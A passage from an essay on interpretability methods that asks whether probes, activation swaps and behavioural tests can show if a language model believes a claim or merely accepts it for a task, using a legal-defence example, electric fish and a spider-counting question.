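Suppose a language model is helping to prepare the defence, and a probe for truth labels "The client is innocent" as true. The probe could be detecting a belief or an acceptance. Swapping the pattern it detects for the opposite one would not show which, because both states guide behaviour, so the model's arguments would change either way.

Friedman and Duede say that a belief should change with the evidence and stay much the same when only the practical stakes change, while an acceptance can vary with the stakes. An investigator could therefore keep the case file fixed and ask the model to write a closing speech, advise the client on a plea, and estimate the chance that a conviction would be overturned. Then she could keep the task fixed and add a witness who saw the client at the scene. If the model treats the client as innocent only when it is arguing for him, "accepts"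 describes its state better than "believes".

Smolin and Wilder's experiment was close to such a test because it varied the stakes while the facts stayed the same. The strongest models made coherent decisions, which is some evidence of belief rather than acceptance in those tasks. That evidence came entirely from output, and a probe could strengthen it. If the probe's reading for a case changed with the facts but not with the stakes, the internal state would be behaving as a belief should.

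Friedman and Duede's central point is that an investigator needs to test a probe in varied situations to know what it has found. A defender of probes can fairly say that nothing prevents researchers from using them in this way, but the defender then accepts that point. Friedman and Duede concede that working inside the model is worthwhile, and they criticise current methods without claiming that no future method could succeed.

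An example from neuroscience supports that point. Weakly electric fish sense their surroundings with an electric field, and change their signals when another fish's field interferes. Scientists studied this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. They realised only after watching fish catch prey that such broad signals mainly serve communication, while prey produce narrow ones. When they applied narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

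### Whether inner evidence can stand alone

The Jacobian lens illustrates Friedman and Duede's argument better than most methods, because it identifies a pattern by the words that the pattern tends to produce. The researchers also judged every swap by what the model wrote next. Evidence from inside the model cannot replace textual evidence, because someone who had only the activations, and had never seen the model answer a question, would have no reason to connect one of these patterns with spiders.

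Measurements inside the model can, however, separate explanations that the text does not. Suppose a model either reached "8" by first identifying the spider or had stored the whole question with its answer. Both explanations make the answer 8 almost certain, so the text has a likelihood ratio of about 1. If replacing the model's internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant" would change the answer to 6 in 70% of cases under the first explanation and 5% under the second (invented figures), seeing that change has a ratio of 14 in favor of the first. Not seeing it has a ratio of 0.30 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.32, which counts against the first explanation, but less strongly. A tester could also ask about many animals described in unfamiliar ways, which might work as well for a question this simple but probably would not in the addition example.

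So Grzankowski is right that output can fail to show which process produced it, and Friedman and Duede are right that nobody can interpret the process without output. Readers of an archived essay usually have neither the model's activations nor examples of its behaviour in varied settings. Anthropic could obtain both for Claude Opus 3. If the company has kept the full prompt for the essay on land tax, it could rerun the model on the text and see whether a rival such as "income" appears in the lens before the essay reaches its conclusion. Replacing the rival with something else would show whether it affected the argument. To find out whether the model believed the conclusion or only accepted it while writing the essay, Anthropic would still have to ask it about land tax in other settings, with different evidence and stakes.
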